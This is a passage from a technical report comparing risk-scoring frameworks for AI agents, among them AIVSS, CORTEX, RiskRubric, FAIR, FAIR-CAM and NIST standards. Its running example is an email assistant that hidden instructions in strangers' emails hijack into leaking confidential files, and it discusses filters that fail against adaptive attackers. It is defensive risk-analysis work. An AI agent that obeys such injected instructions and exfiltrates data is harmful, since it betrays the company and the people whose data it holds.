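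The severity bands hide much of this. Strong mitigation lowers even the maximum score of 10 to 6.7, so no flaw with strong mitigation can be rated High or Critical. OWASP's example of an attacker who takes over the agent that directs all the others scores 10.0. With strong mitigation it would be rated Medium, the same as an unmitigated flaw that might expose very little. Partial mitigation caps the score at 8.3 (10 × 0.83), which is below the Critical band, and a measure can count as partial even if nobody has tested it against realistic attacks.

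At the other end, the uplift can outweigh the flaw's severity. With a factor sum of 8 and the default threat multiplier, the AIVSS score is 7.76 + 0.224 × CVSS before mitigation. Raising CVSS from 0 to 10 therefore adds only 2.24 points, and a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would still be rated High. OWASP's ten worked examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but seven are rated Critical and the other three High, so the ratings don't help a security team decide which to fix first.

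Double counting does less harm here than in CBRA, where one approval could halve the score. Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0, and counting an approval gate as partial mitigation brings its overall score to 7.6. If the assessor also lowers the agent's autonomy from 1 to 0 because of the gate, the overall score drops to 7.2, which is still High.

### Weighted averages

*CORTEX* scores 29 kinds of AI failure by adding six weighted ratings. Likelihood and impact together have a weight of 35%, and residual risk after safeguards has 15%. The rest goes to the sensitivity of the setting, the level of governance, technical exposure and the deployment environment.

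The formula adds the ratings, so the score can stay well above zero even when one rating is zero. In the paper's example of a public chatbot, two kinds of failure have a likelihood of 0 and still score 0.438 out of 1. The worst kind, with the maximum likelihood and impact, scores only 0.770. Controls also have little effect on the score. Lowering residual risk from 0.60 to 0 would reduce the score for prompt injection from 0.756 to 0.666, and the paper's default range for residual risk doesn't go below 0.4.

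The governance rating can also move the score in the wrong direction. *CORTEX* gives a higher value, meaning more risk, to a company with externally audited AI policies than to one whose policies are only documented. A company that improved only its governance could therefore get a higher risk score, so the formula fails the test on controls. The rating may still be a rough sign of how much is at stake, since regulators pay more attention to dangerous uses.

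*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) addresses one weakness of averages by also measuring how concentrated the risk is. Suppose an agent's action scores 0.1 on nine equally weighted risks and 1.0 on a tenth. The average is 19 out of 100, low enough for automatic approval under the paper's sample thresholds, which allow it for any score below 30. The concentration score is 54 out of 100, which should prompt the company to look for the one serious risk. This works only if the company checks the concentration before it approves the action. Reporting the highest single score would be simpler and harder to misread.

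### Arithmetic on rankings

Most of these formulas multiply or add ordinal ratings, which are numbers that only express an order. A blast-radius factor of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. The resulting ranking can therefore depend on which numbers the designers chose for the scale.

Suppose an assessor rates two agents for exposure and for weakness of controls, with low = 1, medium = 2 and high = 3. One agent is medium on both and scores 2 × 2 = 4. The other has high exposure and low weakness, so it scores 3 × 1 = 3 and looks safer. Now suppose high exposure means ten times as much damage as low exposure, so it counts as 10 instead of 3. The second agent then scores 10 while the first still scores 4, which reverses their order even though the assessor's judgements haven't changed.

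OWASP acknowledges part of this problem. It says that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 on its scale needn't mean the same as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It tells users not to average scores across flaws, and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equal because both are Critical. But AIVSS adds ten ordinal ratings to get the factor sum, which is open to the same objection. OWASP also regards the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningful because it crosses a band boundary, although a half-point change in one factor can be enough to cross it.

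Despite this objection, a combined score can still rank two systems reliably if one is worse on both ratings, because any sensible choice of numbers will put them in the same order. The order can depend on the numbers chosen when one system has more exposure and the other has weaker controls, which is when a manager would most want to rely on a formula. An assessor can recalculate the scores with two or three other sets of numbers and treat any pair of systems whose order changes as tied.

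Companies can also use a decision tree instead of arithmetic. OWASP is working on a version of SSVC, a method in which users answer a series of questions to arrive at an action. For the email assistant, users might first answer whether a stranger can give it instructions, then whether it can send data out, and then whether anyone has tested the controls. The company would still have to choose the questions and their order, but everyone could see its choices.

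### Measuring residual risk by attack

A different approach is to attack the finished system with its controls on and count the attacks that succeed. Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) describes a method that measures residual risk through structured attacks and calculates scores from impact, likelihood and attack success rates. Assessors don't have to decide how many points a filter is worth, because a good filter reduces the number of successful attacks.

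The original RiskRubric, launched in September 2025, graded AI models from A to F. The Cloud Security Alliance said at the launch that each model was tested with more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial ones. In *RiskRubric Updates*, Catteddu (2026) announced an expansion to AI agents and the servers that connect them to tools. Several organisations would run the tests, starting with Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk, and a confidence index would show how many of them contributed to a score.

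Even if all 200 test attacks fail, the true success rate could be as high as 1.5% at 95% confidence, and higher against an attacker who adapts. Testers can share blind spots, as filters can, so three testers who use similar attacks may add less confidence than the index suggests.

RiskRubric also combines its ratings into a single score, with new weights of 20% for security and 16% for each of five other qualities. One of the five, "Excessive Agency", covers whether a system stays within its limits and replaces a reputation rating that counted for 5%. With these weights alone, a system that scored 0 for security and 100 for everything else would get 80 out of 100. Catteddu says the scoring will also adjust for each type of system, which could change that figure, but a buyer should still read the security score separately.

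Formulas can also shrink the differences between test results. In one part of its risk score, the AI testing tool Promptfoo multiplies a base value by 0.8 + 0.2 × the attack success rate. For an attack that anyone could carry out, a success rate of 1% gives 1.20 points and a rate of 100% gives 1.50. Rare successes therefore still count, which is reasonable when one success could be a disaster. But a control that cuts the success rate from 100% to 1% removes only about a fifth of the points in that part of the score.

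An attack test measures exposure only as far as the attacks succeed. If the email assistant's filter blocks every test email, the result doesn't show how many files a successful attacker could take. The company can find out by repeating the test with the filter off. Comparing the two results also gives a direct estimate of how much protection the filter adds, without points or weights.

### Checks against real incidents

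The best way to check a score is to rate a group of systems, wait, and see whether the ones with worse scores have more or costlier incidents. Nobody seems to have published such a check for AIRQ, AIVSS or *CORTEX*. Howard and colleagues came closer when they observed that hardened web servers escaped the Code Red worm, but that was a single attack on ordinary software.

Some of the methods use incident reports as inputs. *CORTEX* draws on more than 1,200 reports in the AI Incident Database and bases the likelihood of each failure on how often it appears there. This means the same reports can't be used to check whether the scores predict anything new. The reports are also limited to what people noticed and wrote down. The database has 66 reports of toxic or misleading output but only 2 of users trusting a system too much because of its interface, which is much harder to notice.

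Adversa AI's "validation method" for its evidence penalties is to check that a factor with a known exploit scores higher than a similar factor without one. The penalties guarantee that result in most cases. The check confirms that the calculation works as intended, but it doesn't test whether agents with higher scores suffer more attacks.

A real test would have to account for how many companies use each agent, since a popular product will have more incidents even if it is safer. It would also have to account for how companies use each agent. Adversa AI argues that two agents with the same technical risk can have different rates of compromise if a company bought one through its purchasing process and an employee installed the other privately. The purchased agent gets the company's login rules, monitoring and network restrictions, none of which AIRQ scores. Researchers could start with the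 June 2026 ratings and count later incidents per thousand deployments, but vendors would have to disclose their incident and deployment counts.

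## How FAIR measures controls against attackers

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) estimates how many losses a company will have in a year and how much they will cost. The company can compare these estimates with its own records, whereas a score in points is hard to check because later events aren't measured in points. FAIR also rates a control by the attackers it can stop, so the same filter can allow very different losses depending on who is attacking.

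### From hostile emails to dollars

The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* divides risk into loss event frequency, which is how often losses happen, and loss magnitude, which is what each one costs. Loss event frequency depends on two further factors:

Loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

Threat event frequency is the number of attacks in a year, including those that fail. Susceptibility is the probability that an attack causes a loss. The Open Group's standard calls this "vulnerability", but most security staff use that word for a flaw in software. According to the FAIR Institute's *FAIR Risk Terminology*, the Open Group now accepts "susceptibility" as a synonym, and the institute's 2025 model uses it instead of "vulnerability".

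The standard's text dates from 2021. Linford and Brouch announced newer versions in *Exciting Updates for the Open FAIR Body of Knowledge and Certification Program* (2025) but described the changes as small and mostly about governance, so the definitions probably still hold.

A company with good records can estimate susceptibility by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number of attempts. For companies without such records, The Open Group's *Standard for Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1* gives a second method:

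Susceptibility = P(threat capability > resistance strength)

Threat capability is the skill, time and resources an attacker can apply. Resistance strength is the level of threat capability a control can withstand. Analysts express both as percentiles, so a filter with a resistance strength of 98 stops all but the most capable 2% of attackers. O'Reilly's *The FAIR Risk Ontology*, a chapter summary from the main FAIR textbook, lists "control strength" as another name for resistance strength. In this report, the term also covers controls that detect attacks or limit accidents.

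The table applies the formula to the email assistant. All the figures are invented, and attackers' skills are spread evenly over the range in each column.

| | Attackers of all levels (0–100) | Only strong attackers (90–100) | Strong attackers left after the rest give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails a year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Filter's resistance strength | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Share that succeed | 2% | 20% | 20% |
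| Successful attacks a year | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Loss per successful attack | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Loss per year | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

### The same filter against stronger attackers

The loss rises from $1 million to $10 million between the first two columns, although the filter is the same. In both cases, only attackers in the top 2 points of the scale can beat it, but they make up 2% of the first group and 20% of the second. A vendor that advertises a filter's success rate without describing the attackers has therefore left out half of the measurement.

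A higher success rate doesn't always mean a higher loss, though. In the third column, the weaker attackers have given up, and only the 100 emails from strong attackers remain. The success rate is ten times the original, but the company still loses $1 million. An assessor needs the number of attacks as well as the share that succeed.

The Open Group compares a control to a rope, whose strength has a physical unit and stays the same whatever weight hangs from it. Security controls have no such unit, so analysts can only rate them against attackers. A control's rating can therefore fall even when the control hasn't changed. If a new AI tool helps ordinary criminals write better malicious emails, an email filter that stopped 98% of attackers may stop only 90%, and its resistance strength drops from 98 to 90.

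A rating also applies to only one kind of attack. The filter's rating of 98 is for email. If it doesn't scan files in shared folders, its resistance to a poisoned file there is 0.

Analysts also need to agree on which attackers the scale compares. One of the Open Group's tables ranks attackers within a particular group, such as organised criminals, while the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) ranks them against all attackers. If analysts rank within groups, a filter that stops 98% of amateurs gets the same rating as one that stops 98% of government hackers. The table above uses the FAIR Institute's version, which avoids this problem.

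FAIR can accommodate test results that seem to conflict. Many defences that had stopped nearly all known attacks failed when Nasr and colleagues tested them against adaptive attackers. Both results can be correct for the attackers tested, and an analyst can enter a separate susceptibility for each group. The hard part is estimating how many of the year's 1,000 emails will come from each group.

### Ranges instead of single values

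The Open Group asks analysts to estimate a filter's strength as a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value, because no one can know that it is exactly 98. Analysts should be 90% confident that the true value lies within the range. The Open Group recommends testing this with an exercise by the measurement consultant Douglas Hubbard. The analyst chooses whether to win $1,000 if the true value is in the range or to spin a wheel that pays out $1,000 nine times in ten. An analyst who prefers the wheel has chosen too narrow a range.

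Ranges can reveal losses that single values hide. In separate examples, the FAIR Institute rates a control's strength at 70 to 90 and places attackers between the 50th and 75th percentiles. An analyst who compared only the midpoints, 80 and 62.5, would conclude that no attack succeeds. But the ranges overlap between 70 and 75. If all values within each range are equally likely, 2.5% of attacks succeed. With 1,000 attacks a year and a loss of $50,000 from each successful one, the expected annual loss is $1.25 million.

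Analysts calculate such figures by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws random values from each range thousands of times. Each run simulates one possible year, with its own number of attacks and losses. Analysts can then use the spread of yearly losses to estimate risk, such as a 50% chance of losing more than $100,000 in the next year.

The spread depends on how the program draws the values. Suppose the filter's strength is between 96 and 100, and all 1,000 emails come from attackers between 90 and 100. The average cost is $10 million a year. If the program draws a new filter strength for every email, the high and low values mostly cancel out, and 90% of simulated years cost between about $9 million and $11 million. If it draws one strength for the whole year, that range widens to about $1 million to $19 million. The second method is more realistic for a filter whose strength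 is fixed but unknown, so a manager who receives a narrow range should ask which method produced it.

### Where exposure enters

FAIR has no separate exposure rating, but the attack surface and blast radius affect the result in three places.

The first is contact frequency, or how often an attacker is in a position to act. The FAIR Institute counts a criminal as in contact with a web application if they know about it and can reach it over the internet. By that standard, anyone who has the email assistant's address is in contact with it. Whether they attack it depends on what they expect to gain, how much effort the attack will take and how likely they are to be caught. Giving the assistant access to more valuable files could therefore increase the number of attacks as well as the damage from each one.

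Exposure also determines the number of routes to a loss. The Open Group tells analysts to treat attacks separately if they arrive by different routes with different frequencies or controls. Suppose the company connects the assistant to a shared folder, and outsiders put 100 hostile files there each year. If the filter doesn't scan them and all of them work, the folder adds $5 million a year to the $1 million from email. Averaging the filter's performance across both routes would hide that most of the risk now comes from the folder.

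Access also affects loss magnitude. The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* gives the example of an agent that can read 500,000 personal records. At $150 per record, a full breach would cost $75 million. If the agent could read only 5,000 records, a full breach would cost $750,000.

The model's capability can also affect loss magnitude. The Open Group distinguishes an attacker's ability to get past controls from their "threat competence", which is how much damage they can do afterwards. An attacker who takes over the email assistant can use the assistant's competence instead of their own. A stronger model could therefore raise the loss per attack, even if the attackers are no more skilled.

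The final dollar figure combines exposure and controls, as a composite score does. But if the analyst also reports its factors (1,000 emails, 2%, $50,000), a manager comparing remedies can see which factor each one would change.

### FAIR-CAM and controls that stop working

A filter may have a resistance strength of 98 when it works and 0 after someone switches it off to fix a delivery problem. The FAIR Controls Analytics Model, or FAIR-CAM, accounts for the time when controls are not working.

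The FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* divides controls into three groups. Loss event controls, such as the filter, act on attacks directly. Variance management controls, such as regular checks that the filter is on, keep other controls working. Decision support controls, such as policies and training, help people make better choices about all of these.

For a control that either works fully or not at all, the share of time it works is:

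Reliability = (1 − F/365)^D

F is the number of times a year the control fails, and D is the average number of days before someone repairs it. In the FAIR Institute's example, a firewall in front of a web application fails twice a year. The company checks it every 90 days, so a fault lasts 45 days on average, and the firewall works about 78% of the time. Installing it reduces the yearly chance of a $10 million breach from 10% to about 2%, which lowers the expected loss by roughly $800,000 a year.

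The same failures would do more damage to the email assistant, because attacks arrive every day. Suppose its filter has the firewall's 78% reliability, and every hostile email succeeds while it is off. FAIR-CAM uses a more complex formula for controls that are only partly effective, but a simple average gives a fair idea:

0.78 × 2% + 0.22 × 100% ≈ 24%

The yearly loss rises from $1 million to almost $12 million. Even a perfect filter with the same outages would leave a loss of about $11 million. If the company checked the filter every week, faults would last 3.5 days on average and the loss would be about $1.9 million. In this example, weekly checks would reduce the loss far more than a better filter would.

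FAIR-CAM also specifies which controls depend on each other. To detect an attack, a company needs a log that records it, someone who reads the log, and a way to tell the attack from normal activity. If any of these is missing, detection fails. After detecting the attack, the company must still stop the attacker before the full loss occurs. An assistant can send out a file in seconds, so even a skilled reviewer who reads the log once a day will do little to reduce that loss.

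The FAIR Institute also warns against assuming that a company is 50% susceptible because half its systems have a control, since an attacker can try several systems. If a company runs ten assistants whose filters each work 98% of the time and fail independently, the chance that at least one filter is off at any given moment is 18%.

*Control Physiology*, a 2026 study, simulated a ransomware attack on a hospital 1,000 times. The controls' effectiveness differed by about 17% from the result of FAIR-CAM's formula, mainly because outside changes weakened several controls at once. When a monitoring control failed, faults also built up unnoticed in all the controls it was supposed to check. These results come from a model, not hospital records, but real companies have similar dependencies. Reid and colleagues use the term "foundational controls" for identity systems, logs and shared records that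 other controls rely on. A faulty identity system could weaken the assistant's access limits and its approval process on the same day.

FAIR-CAM is harder to apply to an agent's own decisions than to a control such as a filter. Anyone can check whether a filter is on, but people may disagree about whether an assistant should have forwarded a particular document. In *Taming Agentic AI risks with FAIR-CAM*, Wan accepts that no firm rule determines when an agent's decision counts as a fault, and considers it more reliable to measure overall results, such as whether the company has avoided major financial losses. But a company that waits for a major loss will learn about the fault too late, and one that has had no losses may have been lucky.

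### FAIR-AIR and AI agents

The FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook* adapts FAIR to AI under the name FAIR-AIR. A company identifies where its AI risk comes from, describes specific loss scenarios, quantifies them, chooses treatments and makes a decision. The sources of risk range from employees using unapproved AI tools to companies building their own models. In a sample result, employees have a 5% chance of leaking sensitive information through a language model in the next year, at a cost of $5 million, which gives an expected loss of $250,000 for the year.

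The institute's article on agents uses Meta's Agents Rule of Two as its main rule of thumb. The rule allows an agent at most two of three risky properties. These closely match the lethal trifecta, except that the third covers changing things as well as communicating externally. According to the article, keeping to two "mathematically removes entire loss paths" from the analysis.

This is correct for a loss that needs all three properties. If the email assistant can't send anything outside, its susceptibility to file theft by a stranger is zero, even against attackers at the 99th percentile. With the filter, susceptibility can rise from 2% to 20% against those attackers.

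The article's example of a safer agent, which picks customers for a marketing campaign, has only one of the three properties, but an employee could still misuse it to extract customer data. The article estimates that this would cost about $200,000. The other two properties also have to be truly absent. The article treats the marketing agent's input as trusted because it comes from an internal customer database, but such databases often contain messages and notes that customers wrote themselves.

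If an agent has all three properties and no human approval or other reliable check, the article puts its susceptibility to targeted prompt injection close to 100%. For the email assistant, that would mean losses of up to $50 million a year if all 1,000 emails were targeted attacks. The near-100% estimate is sensible for a determined attacker, because filters work badly against people who adapt. It is too pessimistic for mass-mailed attacks, many of which even a basic filter will stop.

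The article's main worked example is an agent that checks suppliers' security and emails them about problems. It scans 500 suppliers a day, and one scan in 200 produces a damaging email. That is 2.5 damaging emails a day, or about 910 a year, but the article gives the rate as 2.5 a week. At the article's cost of $50,000 to $250,000 per email, the yearly loss would be about $46 million to $228 million, not the $6 million to $12 million it reports. Neither range is realistic, because any company would switch the agent off after the first few threats to its suppliers.

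The article claims that human approval and other controls reduce the loss from $12 million to less than $50,000. Since each damaging email costs at least $50,000, fewer than one a year could get through. Even at the article's lower rate of about 130 damaging emails a year, the controls would have to stop more than 99% of them. The article gives no test results showing that they can, and employees who approve hundreds of routine emails are unlikely to catch that many. Another control has one session read the web pages and a fresh session send the email. This helps only if the first session's findings don't carry the attacker's instructions into the second.

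The FAIR Institute's advice on office assistants is also inconsistent. Its *Navigating the New Frontier* puts AI assistants built into common office software in the lowest of three tiers, where assessors focus on user logins and basic data governance. But the email assistant has all three risky properties, so the article on agents would treat it as a critical risk. The product in *EchoLeak* was an assistant of this kind. A company that followed the tiers could miss the email assistant's main weakness.

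The FAIR Institute's *AI Is Rewriting Cyber Risk* (2026), a report on its June conference in London, says AI risk comes from interactions between people, data, models and outside providers. It calls for continuous assessment instead of occasional reviews. Continuous assessment suits agents whose access changes often, but interactions are difficult to handle in FAIR because the Open Group's standards assume the risk factors are independent.

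### Where the estimates are weakest

FAIR needs loss data, and there is little of it for AI agents. The Open Group acknowledges that good data is hard to find for rare events and that many organisations don't measure their losses. If a company has run an assistant for three years without a loss, the true rate could still be as high as one loss a year (at 95% confidence). The company has probably changed the model during that time, so part of the record comes from a different system. The Open Group labels a risk "unstable" if losses are low only because attacks are rare. That label would fit an assistant that has no working filter but hasn't yet attracted attackers.

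Some successful attacks never enter the data. The Open Group counts a break-in as a loss only after someone detects it. If an AI assistant sends files to a stranger and nobody notices, the company will record no loss and may conclude that its filter works.

Attack tests can fill part of the gap, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* argues that laboratory success rates do not convert directly into real-world risk. One reason is that employees switch off or work around a control that blocks too much of their work. A filter that stops 98% of attacks in a test may therefore stop far fewer in an office.

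Attackers who repeat what works cause a different error. Suppose ten attackers each send 100 emails, and each new wording has a 2% chance of success. If every email has a new wording, about 20 succeed. If each attacker reuses the first wording that works, about 575 succeed, and the calculated loss rises from $1 million to almost $29 million. But that figure is too high, because stealing the same files again usually costs the company much less than the first theft. An analyst can reduce both errors by counting campaigns instead of emails, and estimating the chance that a campaign ever succeeds and its total cost if it does.

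Yearly averages can also hide a ruinous loss, as with the payments agent. Twenty losses of $50,000 every year cost an average of $1 million a year, and so does a single loss of $100 million every hundred years. A company with $30 million in reserves could survive the first but not the second. An analyst using FAIR can show the difference by reporting the chance of losing more than $30 million. The Open Group recommends reporting this way when a manager cares about a particular threshold.

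The estimate of that chance may still be poor. Analysts choose a maximum that they expect the true value to exceed one time in twenty. If their software treats the maximum as a hard limit, the simulation leaves out the worst 5% of outcomes, which may be the ones that would bankrupt the company.

FAIR also measures only the losses of whoever owns the data or system. Harm to customers counts if they sue, leave or complain to a regulator, because those reactions cost the owner money. If an assistant leaked patients' medical records and nobody traced the leak to the clinic, the clinic's loss under FAIR would be close to zero, even if the patients were badly harmed.

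## How NIST sets an impact level before choosing controls

A US federal agency first rates how bad a breach of a system would be, then uses that rating to decide which controls the system needs. The agency ignores controls when it sets the rating, so better controls can't lower it. Unlike a company using FAIR, the agency has to count harm to other people even if that harm costs the agency nothing.

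### The highest of three ratings

The rating follows FIPS 199, a NIST standard that is mandatory for federal agencies and optional for private companies. NIST (2004) explained that agencies could use the standard to find their most important systems by defining the maximum impact a breach could have.

An agency rates three kinds of damage separately. A loss of confidentiality means that someone sees information they shouldn't. A loss of integrity means that someone changes or destroys information, and a loss of availability means that people can't use it when they need it. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199) defines a low impact as a limited adverse effect on the organisation or on individuals, a moderate impact as a serious effect, and a high impact as a severe or catastrophic one, such as a death or a major financial loss.

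A system that handles several kinds of information takes the highest rating among them for each kind of damage. One of the standard's examples is a power plant's control system, which holds both sensor readings and routine office information. Wrong or missing sensor readings could be catastrophic, so the whole system is rated high for integrity and availability. By the same rule, an AI office assistant with access to every folder takes the rating of the most sensitive file it can open.

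A companion standard, FIPS 200, then sets the system's overall level at the highest of the three ratings. Suppose the email assistant can read a client's merger plans, and its confidentiality rating is high because a leak could ruin the company. Its integrity rating might be moderate, since a false email in an employee's name could cause serious trouble with a client, and its availability rating is low because staff can write their own emails. The assistant is therefore a high-impact system. The low availability rating does not lower the overall level, unlike a low criticality score in CBRA, which also sorts systems into tiers.

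This rule also separates the payments agent from the canteen-menu bot, which had the same composite score. The payments agent would be high-impact, because false payment instructions could bankrupt the company, and the menu bot would be low-impact. Ross writes in *New FISMA Standards and Guidelines* that the categories reflect the potential impact "should there be a breach in security", so the assessor assumes that the attack has worked.

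The impact level measures only consequences. Suppose a second assistant can read the same merger plans but accepts only questions that staff type. It gets the same level as the email assistant, even though its attack surface is much smaller. An agent's autonomy and tools affect the level only if they change how much damage a breach could do, and nobody records them separately.

### From the level to tested controls

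NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls, and SP 800-53B lists a starting set, or baseline, for each impact level. The low baseline has about 150 controls and enhancements, the moderate one nearly 290 and the high one 370. Organisations then tailor the baseline to their system. The email assistant is high-impact only because of confidentiality, so the company could justify dropping some controls that serve only availability, such as a backup site.

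NIST uses "control" more broadly than this report does. Its catalogue lists spam filters alongside measures that can remove access altogether, such as least privilege (giving a user or program only the access it needs) and rules about where information may flow. Neither of these two measures is in the baseline for low-impact systems, so an agency could give a low-impact agent far more access than it needs and still meet the baseline, unless it identifies the problem in its risk assessment.

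SP 800-53A describes how to check whether the controls work. Assessors examine documents and settings, interview staff and test the controls, then mark each requirement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". This is stricter than crediting a control because the organization bought it. But the procedure doesn't require assessors to measure an attack success rate, so an email filter could be installed, updated and marked "satisfied" while still letting through one malicious email in ten.

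Only the high baseline includes penetration testing, in which testers attack the system as a criminal would. The impact level therefore affects how much a company learns about the strength of its controls. If the assistant were rated moderate-impact, the company could meet its baseline without having testers attack the filter.

After the assessment, a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The official sees both the assessment results and the impact level. Good results cannot lower the impact level, so the official can still see that an exposure is catastrophic even when every control passes.

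### The steps of SP 800-30

Agencies can use NIST's SP 800-30, a risk assessment guide last revised in 2012, to estimate how likely a breach is. The assessor sets the scope and assumptions, carries out the assessment in six tasks, reports the results and keeps them up to date.

| Task | For the email assistant | Where existing controls enter |
|---|---|---|
| Identify threat sources | A criminal who wants the merger plans | Not yet |
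| Identify threat events | The criminal sends emails with hidden instructions | Not yet |
| Identify vulnerabilities and predisposing conditions | The model can't reliably tell instructions from documents, and the assistant reads strangers' email | A working control makes a vulnerability less severe |
| Determine likelihood | The chance that the criminal tries, and that the attempt does harm | The filter lowers the chance of harm |
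| Determine impact | The damage if the plans leak | A control that limits the damage lowers the rating |
| Determine risk | Likelihood and impact together | Already included |

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. A predisposing condition is a feature of the system or its surroundings that makes harm more or less likely once an attack begins. NIST gives the example of a computer with no outside network connection, which is less exposed to network attacks. Much of what this report calls access would therefore count as a predisposing condition, including the email assistant's ability to send messages to strangers.

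Assessors consider controls in three of the six tasks, so they can easily count the same control twice. On NIST's sample scale, a vulnerability has very low severity if the relevant control is fully in place, tested and effective. An assessor might call the assistant's weakness minor because of the filter, lower the likelihood because the weakness is minor, and then lower it again because of the filter. Severity is not an input to NIST's final table, so no formula requires this double counting. An assessor can avoid it by noting the filter's effect only once, under likelihood.

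### The email assistant on both routes

NIST's sample likelihood scale runs from 0 to 100. Scores of 0 to 4 are very low, 5 to 20 low, 21 to 79 moderate, 80 to 95 high and 96 to 100 very high. Suppose the company reads these scores as percentages and expects a criminal to send the assistant twenty malicious emails. If the basic filter stops 90% of such emails and each email is an independent try, the criminal has an 88% chance of getting at least one through, which is high on NIST's scale. If a better filter stops 95%, the chance falls to 64%, which is moderate.

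The company must also rate the chance that the criminal tries at all, which it considers high. One NIST table combines the two chances into an overall likelihood, and another combines that likelihood with impact. The impact of a leak is high in the first three rows below and low in the last, where the assistant can no longer open confidential files.

| Version | FIPS 199 level | Chance that the attack succeeds | Overall likelihood | SP 800-30 risk of file theft |
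|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | High | High (88%) | High | High |
| Better filter | High | Moderate (64%) | Moderate | Moderate |
| No outside sending | High | Very low (about 0%) | Low | Low |
| No confidential files | Moderate | High (88%) | High | Low |

Removing the assistant's ability to send messages externally reduces the risk of theft more than the better filter, but the impact level stays at high because the assistant can still read the merger plans. Removing the confidential files lowers the level only to moderate, because the assistant can still send a client a false email.

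A company that stops its system from sending information externally still starts from the same 370 controls, which it may find unfair. It can use its risk assessment to argue for dropping some of them, but it must justify each removal separately. The fixed starting point prevents companies from moving a dangerous system into a lower tier by adding an approval button, as they could under CBRA.

The result for the filter depends on what the assessor counts as one attack. A single email has a 5% chance of getting past the better filter, which is low on NIST's scale, while a campaign of twenty has a moderate chance. The categories are also so wide that a filter could cut the criminal's chance from 75% to 25% and the rating would stay moderate. With FAIR's probabilities, the expected loss would fall by two thirds. NIST lets organisations adjust the sample scales, so a company that expects to compare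 filters could use narrower bands.

The table also covers only file theft, so a false summary would need its own row.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023, covers a wider range of harms, including unfair or unsafe decisions, than the security standards do. NIST says organisations can use it alongside the older framework for security and privacy risk, because an AI system's security is closely tied to that of the computers it runs on.

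The AI framework defines risk much as SP 800-30 does, as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It prescribes no formula for combining them. Organisations can use numbers, descriptions or both, and should document the risks they can't measure. NIST says measurement is hard partly because reliable metrics are scarce, a system may behave differently in the laboratory and in use, and a company that buys a model may not know how its developer measured the risks. It also warns that a risk nobody can measure isn't necessarily high or low.

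Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its goals. NIST doesn't set a tolerance, since the right level depends on the use, the law and the organisation, and can change over time. But it says development and deployment should stop safely if the risk is unacceptable, for example if severe harm is already happening. The email assistant's owner would have to decide whether, say, a 1% yearly chance of losing the merger plans is acceptable.

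The framework also calls for organisations to document residual risk for users and for companies that buy the system. If the assistant's vendor did this and disclosed, for example, that its filter missed 10% of the attacks the vendor tried, the assistant's owner could use that figure in SP 800-30's likelihood task.

Because the framework has no formula, it avoids the arithmetic problems of AIRQ and CBRA, but two companies can follow it faithfully and still rate the same assistant very differently.

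### NIST's work on AI agents in late 2026

NIST has several projects that could eventually make such ratings more consistent. Their names changed this autumn, but they still cover the same ordinary AI systems. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that federal agencies must now prefer that term in official documents.

The AI control overlays (COSIS, formerly COSAiS) are the closest to SP 800-53. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a full set of controls that results from tailoring a baseline. NIST plans voluntary overlays for different uses of AI. In its slides from a public meeting in May, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), NIST says that the controls for AI will largely resemble those for other software and that assessors can use the existing procedures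 in SP 800-53A.

The overlays are behind schedule. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that NIST expected to publish a draft for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications, that summer. But NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October, offers only an annotated outline from January. The overlays for single agents and for groups of agents are still proposals. NIST received more than 500 responses when it asked for advice on securing agents, and Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists an agent-specific overlay among the most common requests.

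The proposed categories distinguish single agents from groups of agents but don't account for how powerful each agent is. An agent that reads a calendar and one that runs the payroll would both fall under the single-agent overlay. Those two would probably have different impact levels, but two agents that hold the same data and have very different tools might have the same one.

Anthropic and Microsoft also said in their responses that the government's existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. If the email assistant sends out the merger plans, it uses a valid account and real permissions, so a company that watches only for break-ins might not notice.

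The second project, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. Its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025), covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft ranks security goals by urgency from 1 to 3, but these priorities are not risk ratings for systems. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for an April meeting, NIST says it would prefer to drop them, partly because priorities differ between industries. The project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

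The Profile may come closest to rating an agent's exposure. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the May meeting suggests that organisations set permitted levels of autonomy and classify agents' risk by use, potential impact and level of access. These factors are sensible, but NIST gives no scale for any of them, so each organisation would have to create its own.

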